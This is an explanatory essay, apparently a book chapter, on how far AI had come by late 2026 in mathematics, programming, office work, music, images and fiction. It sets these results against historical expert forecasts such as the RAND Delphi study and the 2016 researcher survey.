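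Building a LEGO set requires precision over a very long series of steps. Robots have copied small LEGO structures, but there seems to be no public demonstration of one that can build any set it is given. A robot that placed each brick correctly 99.5% of the time, matching Gobano's rate for towels, would have a less than 1% chance (0.995^1000) of finishing a 1,000-piece set without a mistake. To finish reliably, it would have to notice misplaced bricks, remove them without breaking the rest, and carry on.

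## Mathematics, programming and office work

Computers did clerical work before they proved theorems. In late 1951 the British catering firm J. Lyons began using LEO, a computer its own engineers had built, to calculate the value of its bakeries' weekly output. The first program to find proofs, the Logic Theorist, followed in 1956. The popular forecast that routine mental work would come before expert reasoning was right about these early years. But few people expected AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis while it was still failing at long office jobs.

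### Searching for proofs and checking them

Newell, Simon and Shaw tested the Logic Theorist on *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program had five axioms and a few rules for getting one formula from another. It worked backwards from the formula it had to prove, searching for an axiom or an earlier theorem that led to it. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter.

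In this kind of search, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible moves at each step, there are 10 billion sequences of ten steps and 100 billion billion of twenty. Heuristics remove many of these, but not enough to make searching for a long proof practical.

A better method already existed for the simple logic in that chapter. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang programmed a computer with a procedure that can always determine whether a formula in this logic is provable, and it proved more than 200 of the book's theorems in under an hour. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no such procedure exists for mathematics as a whole.

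Programs that searched under fixed rules settled a few open problems. In 1996, the program EQP proved a sixty-year-old algebra conjecture after combining equations for about eight days. That problem suited a computer unusually well because it could be stated in three short equations and its proof consisted of more equations. For most open problems, a mathematician has to decide which new concepts to define and which intermediate results to aim for. The rules of logic don't help with those decisions, and programs that only searched made little progress on such problems.

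Other researchers wrote software that checked proofs people had already found. *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026) traces these programs back to Automath, which the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn created in 1967. In a machine-checked proof, somebody writes every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. Readers then don't have to trust the proof's author, but they still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

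Even leading mathematicians have wanted this kind of check. In December 2020 Peter Scholze publicly asked for help verifying one of his theorems because he was not entirely sure of the proof, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). Lean had no part in finding that proof. AI systems can now translate proofs into Lean. Kevin Buzzard, who had been translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that an Anthropic model had finished first. The model was working from an argument that mathematicians had published in the 1990s.

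### From contest problems to open ones

Language models were poor at mathematics at first. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a test of 12,500 problems from school competitions, and the best model answered about 7% correctly. Three years later, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although people had to translate the problems into Lean and some solutions took up to three days.

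In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems in English and solved five of the six within the contestants' time limit, enough for gold. A timeline from Lean's developers also lists a gold that month for Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, which wrote its proofs in Lean.

Competition problems have fairly short solutions using school methods, but problems in FrontierMath, a test from the research group Epoch AI, may not. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes Tier 4, the hardest part of the test, as 50 original problems that typically take a specialist at least several hours and in the worst cases take days. A computer grades the final answers. henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before.

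| Model | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% |

The last score is for a revised version of the test, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives some evidence that this doesn't explain its models' success. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of those it did not.

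Every FrontierMath problem had a known answer, so the next step was to solve problems that nobody had solved. OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August 2026, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

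On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reported that they fell into 372 groups of results and that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. The model therefore produced results on roughly one problem in eleven. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

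One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the best standard approximation method is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. In Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, she calls the manuscript "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She also found that it relied on a strange construction unlike the ones she knew. If the construction is new, the model did the part of the job that the old search programs could not.

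Two further results followed in late November. On the 23rd, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two quantities that look almost the same. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For an n × n table, computers can find the determinant in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n. The conjecture says that no method built from additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that Anthropic's proof shows the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

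exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. A fixed power n^k equals exp(k × log n), and however large k is, (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows it. The best known method takes about 2^n operations, so there is still a huge gap between what the proof rules out and what anyone can do. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that mathematicians had developed to attack this problem. Both take a more direct route.

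The next day OpenAI settled that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices by the fastest possible method grows as about n^2.25. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and Volker Strassen had improved on it in 1969. Aaronson (2026), *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the answer would be n². The model's result therefore contradicted what these experts believed.

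### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

According to Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, but made progress on a related problem. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and tightly limits how far the count of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate.

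Alpöge released only Lean code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, noted. Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any such code. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four:

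- **Is the formal statement the right one?** Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Buzzard shows how easily this can go wrong with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that forgets to exclude zero. It is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools confirmed that it did.
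- **Could it be exploiting a bug in Lean?** Volunteers ran the proof through several other checkers, written in different programming languages.

Not all of OpenAI's October papers had been through these tests. About 45% came with Lean code, but for around 38 theorems the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

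The Riemann proof also involved more human help than the October results. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is the best evidence of how hard a problem AI can help to solve, but the October results are better evidence of what AI can do alone.

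### Programming

AI's programming ability improved in a similar way, but over a longer period. In June 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. The OpenAI model behind it, Codex, wrote a correct short function on its first attempt for 29% of 164 test problems.

Fixing a fault in a large existing program is much harder, because you first have to find it. In October 2023 researchers at Princeton and elsewhere published SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problems that users reported in open-source software. The best model fixed about 2% of them. By late 2025 leading models were fixing about 80% of a subset that people had checked for fairness.

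Programming jobs done by AI became much larger in 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. A job like this has an unusually clear target because the new program should do exactly what the old one did, whereas building a new product also requires deciding what it should do.

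OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the internal research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Those two rates fit the old forecast quite well. The agents were better at monitoring training runs than at designing software, and monitoring is closer to clerical work. However, researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the rates partly reflect what they thought an agent could do. The median researcher also used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which many employers could not afford.

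Skill at mathematics also does not guarantee equal skill at programming. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored below Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software index.

### Why office jobs are still hard

Whether office work came before expert reasoning depends on what counts as office work. Adding up a payroll is a routine task, and computers took it over in the 1950s. Most of what clerks do now is the work that was left, such as chasing missing forms, working out what a customer meant, and dealing with cases the software rejected. This work can be very dull, but much of it isn't routine in the economists' sense.

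AI improved quickly at simulated customer service, which is among the easier parts of this remaining work. In June 2025 the software company Sierra published τ²-bench, a test in which an AI agent helps a simulated customer of a phone company while following written company policy. At the time, no model had scored above 49% on the phone company tasks. GPT-5 scored 97% two months later, within weeks of the gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad. The conversations are short, though, and the policy is all in one document.

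AI is still less reliable at longer office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the test that includes filing an expense claim while emails keep arriving, at roughly 40 minutes a task. The same model scored about 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. In June the best agent had completed about a fifth of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, so this may be a very large improvement, but the two figures may not be comparable. If OpenAI's score gives credit for partly finished tasks, the real improvement is smaller.

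It seems odd that a system could solve problems that take mathematicians days and then make a mess of an expense claim. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a model has only a 5% chance of proving a theorem each time it tries, but a checker can recognise a correct proof. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.95^100 = 0.994

Now suppose an agent handles an insurance claim in 50 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance that it makes no mistake is

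0.99^50 = 0.605

The agent is far more reliable at each step than the model is at each proof, but it still gets two claims in five wrong. It would have to get 99.9% of the steps right to handle 95% of claims correctly. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation may overstate how often they fail. But they can't correct some mistakes by trying again, such as paying the wrong person.

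People also expect a much higher success rate in office work than in mathematical research. Solving one open problem in eleven made October 2026 a historic month for mathematics, but a claims clerk with that success rate would soon be fired.

The other difficulty is missing information. A mathematical problem is usually complete as written, and a model can use published theorems to solve it. An office worker may need to know that the finance director never approves taxis, or that a form changed last Tuesday. A new employee learns these things by asking colleagues and making small mistakes. An agent that starts each job with no memory of earlier ones needs them in writing, and often nobody has written them down.

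This suggests that offices could automate some work by keeping better records, even without a better model, much as engineers rearranged factories for robots. A test score may also be a poor guide to a model's performance in a particular office, because whoever writes a test has to supply the information needed to pass it.

### Four milestones in mental work

The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers included four milestones that belong here.

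| Milestone | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Write simple, readable Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | Met: first demonstrated in 2021, reliable by about 2023 |
| Do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | Met in late 2025 |
| Routinely produce mathematics that top journals would publish, including choosing what to prove | Proofs: met in autumn 2026. Choosing what to prove: not clearly met |
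| Handle telephone banking as well as human staff, without annoying customers more | Not clearly met |

The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Those problems and their solutions had been public for almost a year, which might have helped. In December a system from the startup Axiom solved all 12 of the new problems and proved its answers in Lean, though for some it needed more time than the contestants had. Late 2025 is therefore a reasonable date for AI reaching top human scores on the Putnam.

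In research, the ability to choose what to prove is hard to score. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is clearly publishable, but people posed that question and the other famous ones. Aaronson gives an example closer to ordinary research. Sanjeev Khanna and two co-authors posted a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, and wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas. They then checked and simplified the argument. That problem had also been well known for decades. An AI that regularly posed questions mathematicians wanted to work on would show that AI can choose what to prove.

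Telephone banking looked like the most ordinary of the four milestones. Today's voice systems can hold a conversation and order a replacement card, so a first demonstration is clearly possible. To meet the milestone, a system must also handle unusual requests as well as human staff do and annoy customers no more than staff do.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried something close to this in 2025. It introduced a voice bot and announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, then reversed the cuts in August and apologised. The union said calls had been increasing and managers had been helping to answer the phones because they had to. The bot may still have handled simple calls well, and voice systems have improved since. To show that a machine now meets the milestone, a bank would have to assign similar calls to machines and staff at random, then compare how many problems each solved and how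 many customers complained.

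## Writing, pictures and music

Decades before computers could write a decent page of prose, they made pictures and music that audiences enjoyed. People had written most of the rules behind this early work by hand, so it was easy to credit them rather than the computers.

### AARON, EMI and Douglas Hofstadter

The British painter Harold Cohen began writing AARON, a drawing program, in the early 1970s and worked on it until he died in 2016. He gave it rules about how to close a line into a shape, which shapes could overlap and, later, how human limbs bend. AARON applied these rules with some random choices, which let it keep producing new drawings. It did not learn from other pictures, so the ideas about what makes a good drawing came from Cohen. For years he also coloured many of the drawings himself.

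EMI, short for Experiments in Musical Intelligence, worked from examples. The American composer David Cope started it in 1981, when he was stuck on a commission for an opera. Roughly, it composed like this:

1. Cope entered scores by one composer, and the program cut them into short fragments.
2. It labelled each fragment by its job in the phrase, such as building tension or coming to rest.
3. It looked for small patterns that recurred in several pieces, which Cope called signatures, and kept them whole.
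4. It put fragments together in a new order, choosing ones that joined smoothly and did the right job at each point.

In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces in the style of Bach. One was by Bach, one by the computer program EMI and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. The audience thought EMI's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that a program would write nothing beautiful until it had emotions as complex as a person's. To compose like Chopin or Bach, it would have to live in the world, "fighting its way through the maze of life". He also predicted that no program that could only play chess would ever beat every human player, and Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997.

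In the mid-1990s Hofstadter played one of EMI's Chopin-style mazurkas on the piano, and it moved him. He later presented a real Chopin mazurka and one of EMI's at the Eastman School of Music, and many of the faculty thought EMI's was the real one. He saw three gloomy explanations: Chopin, music or the human mind was shallower than he had believed. A less gloomy explanation is that the feeling came with the fragments EMI reused, in which case its source was still a human composer's experience.

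Hofstadter changed his mind about language models much faster. In 2022 he called GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, "cluelessly clueless" because it confidently answered nonsense questions, such as what the record time was for walking across the English Channel. A year later he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He still complained that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice sounded nothing like him.

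### Text, pictures, songs and video since 2020

| | Early system | Tools for the general public |
|---|---|---|
| **Text** | GPT-3, mid-2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| **Pictures** | DALL•E, January 2021 | Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, summer 2022 |
| **Songs with vocals** | Jukebox, April 2020 | Suno, December 2023; Udio, April 2024 |
| **Video** | Make-A-Video, September 2022 | Runway Gen-2, 2023, for short silent clips; Veo 3, May 2025, with sound |

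AI-generated songs were demonstrated early but took a long time to become useful. OpenAI's Jukebox could sing in the style of well-known artists in April 2020, but the sound was muffled and each minute of music took about nine hours to produce. Image generation went from a first demonstration to free software in 19 months. Video was slower, partly because every second needs two dozen or more images that are consistent with one another. In clips from early 2023, faces melted and food passed through people's hands.

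All four were in everyday use by the middle of 2025, when no robot on sale could do a household's laundry.

### How an image generator works

Stable Diffusion, DALL•E 2 and many other image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The developers start with hundreds of millions of pictures that have captions. They mix each one with random noise, like the speckle on an old television:

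noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The picture is almost clean when a is close to 1 and almost pure noise when a is close to 0. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level, and estimates the noise. The developers know exactly what noise they added, so they can correct every estimate.

To make a new picture, the program runs this in reverse:

1. It fills a canvas with random noise.
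2. The network estimates the noise twice, once with the user's description and once without it.
3. The program exaggerates the difference between the two estimates.
4. It removes a little of the estimated noise and repeats the process, often 20 to 50 times.

The third step is what makes the picture fit the description closely. If u is the estimate without the description and c is the estimate with it, the program uses

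estimate = u + w × (c − u)

where w is often about 7. If u is 0.30 and c is 0.34 at some point on the canvas, the result is 0.30 + 7 × 0.04 = 0.58. A small hint in the description therefore has a large effect on the picture. If w is too high, the colours become garish.

The network learns what pictures are like from the ones people have already made, so nobody has to specify what makes a picture good. Frey and Osborne expected that step to delay the automation of creative work.

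### Blind comparisons

When people say machines can do creative work, they may mean that audiences accept the results, that audiences seek them out, or that machines invent new forms. Blind tests, in which people judge a work without knowing who made it, measure acceptance.

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style. People identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The five poems that people least often attributed to a human were all by real poets. In a second experiment, people who didn't know the source rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Most participants did not read poetry regularly, and the AI poems were easier to understand.

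Expert readers can reach the opposite verdict. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared passages by writers with graduate training in creative writing with passages by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each passage was up to 450 words long and imitated the style of one of 50 award-winning authors. The judges were 28 readers with the same kind of training as the writers and 516 college-educated general readers, who made 10,920 choices between pairs of passages.

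When the chatbots worked only from instructions and examples, the expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. General readers had no clear preference when judging which passage was closer to the author's style. When judging quality, they chose the AI passage in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model.

The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, at a median cost of about $81 an author, and the experts switched to preferring the AI's writing. Their preferences are given here as odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and a number above 1 means a preference for the AI.

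| Expert readers' judgement | Chatbots given instructions | ChatGPT trained on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Quality of writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |

The extra training removed many of the clichés that had made the chatbots' writing recognisable. Hofstadter's complaint about GPT-4 was therefore probably fair, but it concerned a model that had been prompted to imitate a particular writer without this extra training.

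The experts also agreed with one another much more than the public did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their first-round agreement on quality was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the public. The public's preference for AI prose is thus an average of very different tastes. Since 450 words is about a page, the study can't show whether a model could hold either group's interest for a whole novel.

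Artists have a smaller advantage with pictures. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked about 11,000 readers to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work. The median score was 60%, and professional artists averaged 66%. AI made the two pictures that readers liked most. Alexander had chosen AI pictures without obvious giveaways, so the results reflect the best AI pictures more than typical ones.

The best-known figure for songs comes from a survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries that Ipsos ran for the French streaming service Deezer (2025). Participants heard two AI tracks and one human track. The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists* reports that 97% couldn't tell the AI tracks from the human one, and that 80% wanted clear labels.

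That figure is less informative than it sounds. If people had to get all three tracks right, random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. A success rate of 3% is well below that, so either the choice of tracks must have misled people or many of them answered that they didn't know.

Flavio Figueiredo and colleagues ran a more careful test in 2025, using songs that ordinary users had made with Suno. Listeners heard a human song and an AI song and were asked which was which. They did little better than chance when the two songs were unrelated, but were right about two times in three when the songs were similar. This suggests that many people can hear a difference when they have a similar song for comparison, which radio listeners usually don't have.

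### What people choose to hear and read

AI-generated music makes up a large share of uploads but a very small share of listening. Deezer received 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in late 2025, about 34% of the total. The Decoder later reported about 75,000 a day, over 44% of all uploads. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), these tracks get 1% to 3% of streams.

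Deezer (2026) identified up to 85% of the 2025 streams on AI tracks as fraudulent, which usually means that somebody used bots to collect royalties. If the same rate still applied, genuine streams of AI tracks would make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

This comparison needs care because Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations, so fewer people come across them. Most new songs by unknown people get very few listeners too, and all new songs compete with decades of old ones. It would be fairer to compare AI tracks with tracks that equally obscure human artists uploaded in the same week. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits when people worry about AI music.

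Its figures count only fully generated tracks. The study reported in Kielty's *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (2026) also included AI-assisted songs. Submitters had labelled about a third of the songs as human-made.

A few such songs have been popular. "Walk My Walk", by a virtual singer called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in 2025 (ArtistDirect, *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music*, 2026). This was a minor success, because few people now buy downloads and about a thousand sales are enough to appear on that chart. The "Puerto Rico Song" was more successful. Wexler called it "endlessly catchy" in *The ‘Puerto Rico Song’ Is the Song of the Summer* (2026).

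In Australia, the producer Josh Fawaz remade Madonna's "Like a Prayer". Green (2026) reported in *Australian Commercial Radio On AI Music* that the remake made up a quarter of daytime plays of Australian music on key stations. Jenke (2026), in *Josh Fawaz Adds AI Credit To Madonna Rework Following Backlash*, found that the credits had been changed to list AI-generated vocals and drums. However, listeners had liked the original song since 1989, and they don't choose what a radio station plays.

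The strongest case is "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) reported that it had reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, and called it the first AI-generated hit on the chart. *Fenix Flexin Announces Headlining Tour* (2026), from his publicist, Audible Treats, claimed more than 45 million streams by July and noted that the magazine Complex had ranked it the eighth-best song of the year. Stereogum, by contrast, thought the song "genuinely terrible".

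The extent of AI's role in making "Rubberz" is disputed. The producer Medasin argued that the song came from Treblo, a program that turns lyrics into finished songs. He easily reproduced the vocal style with the program and pointed out that the filename of one early clip included Treblo's former name. *One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With AI* (Catlin, 2026) reports that Medasin thought the rapper, Fenix Flexin, had layered his real voice over the program's output. Treblo's own detector rated the song "very likely" to have been made with Treblo, and the company says the detector wrongly flags fewer than one song in 10,000. After months of denials, Fenix Flexin said AI was involved but had nothing to do with the recording process.

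Books are similar, with many obscure titles and a few disputed successes. In *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, Rogelberg (2026) reported a study that found thousands of self-published books on Amazon that were at least half AI-generated. According to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), the romance novelist Coral Hart says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names. That is about one every two days, even if she started on 1 January 2025.

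The same article reports that the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition of a novel by the Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, citing undisclosed use of AI. The book, *C'était ça ou mourir*, had already left the competition for the Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize. Diario de Cultura's *La novela francesa acusada de ser escrita con IA aumenta sus ventas* (2026) reported that the novel's French sales kept rising after the accusations and overtook the established best-sellers. Some buyers were probably curious about the scandal. No public measure exists of how much of the text AI wrote.

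After Rie Qudan's novel *Tokyo Sympathy Tower* won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in January 2024, she said that about 5% of it came word for word from ChatGPT. Most of that was dialogue for a chatbot in the story.

In the most successful of these cases, the public often did not know, or could not be sure, that a machine had been involved. They are good evidence that people will seek out a song or a book that a machine helped to make, but not that people want such work because a machine made it. The demand for labels suggests that many would rather avoid machine-made work.

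### Do machines only recombine?

The usual reply to this is that machines only rearrange what people have already made. Frey and Osborne wrote that recombining Mozart and Schubert will not produce the music of Arvo Pärt, a modern composer known for his very sparse style. They also cited an experiment that compared AI's solutions to business problems with people's. The AI's solutions were potentially very valuable but generally less novel.

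The hits of 2026 fit this description. "Rubberz" is a pastiche of 1980s synth-pop, and the Australian hit is a cover. But it is hard to say what would count as more than recombination. All English prose rearranges the same words, and Duchamp's *Fountain* combined a urinal with an art gallery. Systems do differ in the size of the pieces they recombine. EMI reused whole fragments of Bach, whereas a diffusion model usually stores no pieces of pictures and works from patterns learned across millions of them.

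It also matters how much human work would pass the same test. An illustrator who draws a handshake for a bank's website follows a brief, and the bank would not want a new style of art. Hart knows of authors who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters to keep up with Amazon's preference for monthly releases, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). Frey and Osborne acknowledged that combinations of existing styles could be worth a lot of money in music, film and interior design. The share of paid creative work that goes beyond combining existing styles is probably small, though nobody seems to have measured it.

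Machines could therefore do most of the work that illustrators and songwriters are paid for even if they can't originate new forms. A 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser with 293 writers gives some reason to suspect that they can't. Writers who received ideas from GPT-4 produced very short stories that readers enjoyed more, but the stories were more alike than those written without help. A new form has to differ from what everyone else is doing.

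One possible exception is "Italian brainrot", a craze of early 2025 that paired AI pictures of creatures, such as a shark in trainers, with nonsense narration in mock Italian. It was arguably a new form, and it would hardly have existed without image generators. But people thought of the creatures and chose which to post, so the generators were closer to a tool like a camera than to an artist.

People also take time to recognise new artistic forms. Critics mocked the first Impressionist exhibition in 1874, and the exhibition mattered because other painters took up the style. If a machine had produced something equally important in 2025, people might still think it was a mistake.

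### The essay, the best-seller and the hit song

The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers included four milestones in creative work: an essay, a best-seller, a hit song, and a song that listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. No published test seems to settle whether AI has reached the last one.

| Milestone | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade and pass a plagiarism detector | Met: first demonstrated by late 2022, reliable from about March 2023 |
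| Write a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list | No confirmed case |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40, and output it as a complete audio file | Close: number 58 in summer 2026 |

The date for essay writing is the easiest to establish. ChatGPT could write a passable essay in November 2022, though it sometimes invented its sources. In March 2023 OpenAI reported GPT-4's scores on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. It scored 5, the top grade, in US history, an exam that includes essays, but only 2 in English literature. Plagiarism detectors of the time looked for copied passages, and a newly generated essay has few. The survey did not ask about software that detects AI writing.

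The best-seller milestone is hard to date because authors have good reasons to keep quiet about using AI. Orélien's novel sold well in France, but nobody has established that a machine wrote most of it, and the milestone specifies an American list. A machine-written book could already have been on that list under someone's pen name. The milestone requires only a book "good enough" to get there, but sales are the only accepted way to judge that, and they also depend on publicity and an author's existing readers.

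The same problem affects the song. "Rubberz" had a well-known rapper's name on it, and the argument over how he made it brought free publicity. If Medasin is right, Treblo produced a nearly complete recording and the rapper added a layer of his own voice. The song would then fail a strict reading even if it had reached number 40, though a generous reader could argue that reaching number 58 takes about the same musical skill.

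New rules may soon make the chart a worse test. In July 2026, the three largest record companies proposed that global charts should admit a song only if a human had mainly created it and any AI tool involved was properly licensed. In August, according to Rock 102's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026), Australia's recorded music industry decided to bar wholly AI-generated tracks from its official charts. Under such rules, millions of people could love a machine-written song that is not allowed to chart. Simon and Newell's 1957 prediction about chess made an exception for rules of this kind.

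## What AI researchers predicted task by task

Surveys in which many experts predict dates for the same list of tasks are a better test of the predicted order than Simon and Newell's forecasts, which came from two people and covered only four achievements.

### Surveys from 1964 to 1973

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran one of the first expert forecasting surveys. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes how 82 experts used the Delphi method to forecast up to fifty years ahead. Over four rounds, the experts filled in questionnaires separately, seeing a summary of everyone's answers before they answered again. Avoiding face-to-face debate was meant to stop them from giving way to a persuasive speaker or clinging to an opinion they had defended in public.

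One of the six panels dealt with automation. It considered 25 developments, which Gordon and Helmer ranked by the year in which the median expert gave each an even chance of having happened. Six of them are useful here, in the panel's order:

1. Automation of office work and services, displacing a quarter of the workforce
2. Automatic translation with correct grammar
3. Automated interpretation of medical symptoms
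4. Robots that collect refuse, do housework and inspect sewers
5. A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests
6. Automated highways and cars that steer themselves

The panel expected the first two between 1974 and 1979, and the robots and the IQ machine by 2000. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, rightly credited RAND's experts with foreseeing automatic translation, but fluent translation took about forty years longer than they expected.

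The panel predicted the order of developments more accurately than their dates. As it expected, office computers and translation programs came well before household robots. Machines that are very good at written tests also came well before the robots, though the panel had expected them slightly after. None of the 25 developments was about art, music or fiction, so the study can't be used to test whether creative work comes last.

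*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reports a Delphi study in which AI experts gave two dates for each imagined product, one for a prototype and one for a commercial version. This was sensible because the gap between the two can be decades, as it was for driving. In the large surveys that began in 2016, respondents give only one date.

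Other early surveys asked about intelligence in general. Muehlhauser (2016) describes one from 1972, in which 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. About 27% expected them within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. These answers can't show which abilities the scientists expected first, because each gives a single date for every kind of thinking. Forecasts for a particular kind of machine could also be too vague to be useful. In 1978 a reporter wrote that John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, thought household robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away".

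### The 2016 survey

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 21% of them replied. The survey covered 32 milestones, but each respondent saw a random selection, so each milestone got between 24 and 52 answers.

The researchers predicted when each milestone would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. A milestone could therefore be feasible some time before anyone demonstrated it publicly.

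Some respondents named the year by which a milestone had a 50% chance of being feasible, while others gave the chance that it would be feasible within a set number of years. The two questions often produced different forecasts, although they should have produced the same one. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) reports that, for the hit song, people who named a year gave a 50% chance within ten years, while people asked about the next ten years gave only a 27.5% chance. Grace and colleagues averaged the two forecasts for every milestone, so the difference affects the dates more than the order.

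These are the ten milestones whose outcomes the last three sections described.

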